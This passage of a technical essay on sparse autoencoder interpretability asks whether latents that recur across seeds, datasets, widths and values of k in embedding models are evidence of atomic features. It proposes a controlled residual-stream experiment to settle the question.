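Embedding models are a favourable place to look for atoms. Their vectors summarise whole texts, so topics, names and languages probably account for much of what they contain. A language model's residual stream also has to carry grammar, position and intermediate results for later layers to use. Embeddings also take little compute to reuse, and the autoencoders were trained on each vector more than 20 times on average. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test.

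There is little evidence from residual streams, and it is mixed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, an online post, compared autoencoders on the same residual layers and found that the choice of training data affected the latents most and the seed affected them less. In the embedding results, changing the data similarly left fewer matches than changing the seed did at width 4,096. This is consistent with the atomic theory, because different data make different atoms common. But the theory does not predict how large the overlap should be, so almost any figure above chance would support it.

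### Matches without atoms

The matches are not due to chance, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A shared seed doesn't explain them either. Paulo and Belrose report that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which could inflate comparisons within that collection. But when Peng and colleagues replaced three of their Gemini dictionaries with versions trained from another seed, almost the same share of latents persisted.

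Latents can match without being atoms. An equal blend of two perpendicular atoms has a similarity of 0.71 with each, enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. One latent at width 2,048 was mainly the direction for "ab" blended with some of the direction for "a". The reported decomposition implies that its similarity to the pure "ab" atom would be roughly 0.85, so this blend would count as a persistent atom. Comparing strengths is a useful second check, but correlated properties can pass that too.

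Structure in the text, such as the component that texts about jazz share, could also make separate runs agree, even if the whole space is not a sparse sum of atoms. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary had a partner in the Nemotron one whose strengths correlated at 0.7 or more. The models may share atoms, or both may preserve the same groupings of texts.

Principal components are too weak a baseline to settle the matter. They must be perpendicular, and when two have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate both, so they would match poorly across datasets whether or not atoms existed. Clusters would have been a better comparison, since they too can recur across datasets without any additive features. Peng and colleagues trained K-means clusters but used them only to compare how common the groups were at each size.

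### The choice of k

The recovery principle holds for dictionaries with k = K, but nobody knows K for a real model. A defender of the atomic theory can therefore attribute any composite latent to a k that was too small. This explanation is sometimes plausible. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 while the width grew from 3,072 to 98,304. If the true number of active features is higher than that, the atomic theory would predict the Einstein result.

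One of the theory's best examples also depends on k. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128, the latent for words starting with "a" no longer vanished at intermediate widths. Its original disappearance therefore came mostly from too few active latents, and its return at large widths came partly from the larger k. This supports their claim that splitting is avoidable, but it weakens the idea that width alone makes a parent latent disappear and return.

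At width 4,096, however, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of atoms that persisted from 73 to 59 per cent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 per cent for Nemotron. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap between seeds as k rose. Between 20 and 28 per cent of the atoms at width 4,096 had no match in the dictionary with the other k, so changing k alone replaces a substantial part of the dictionary. Without an independent way to find the right L0, neither side can tell whether a given disagreement comes from the model or from the setting.

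### An experiment that could separate the views

A decisive test would use the residual stream of a language model, with several seeds, widths and datasets, and a full range of k at each width. A solver such as ConSDL would reduce the disagreement caused by poor optima. Two latents should count as a match only if their similarity is well above 0.7, perhaps 0.95, and they tend to be active on the same inputs. Researchers would then repeat the decomposition of atoms into smaller parts on the matched latents.

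If the atomic theory is right, then at some value of k the same common latents should recur across seeds, datasets and all larger widths, and larger dictionaries should add new latents to this set. Wide dictionaries should also no longer contain composites such as "blue square". If Leask and colleagues are right to doubt that canonical units exist, the preferred latents should keep changing with width at every k, including those for common properties.

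The same procedure also needs a control on data known not to be built from atoms. Researchers could generate artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones, but build them from clusters or smooth curved surfaces instead of sparse sums of atoms. If 70 per cent of latents persisted in this control too, persistence would not be evidence for atoms. A second artificial dataset, built from true atoms with realistic correlations, would show how much agreement to expect if the theory is correct.
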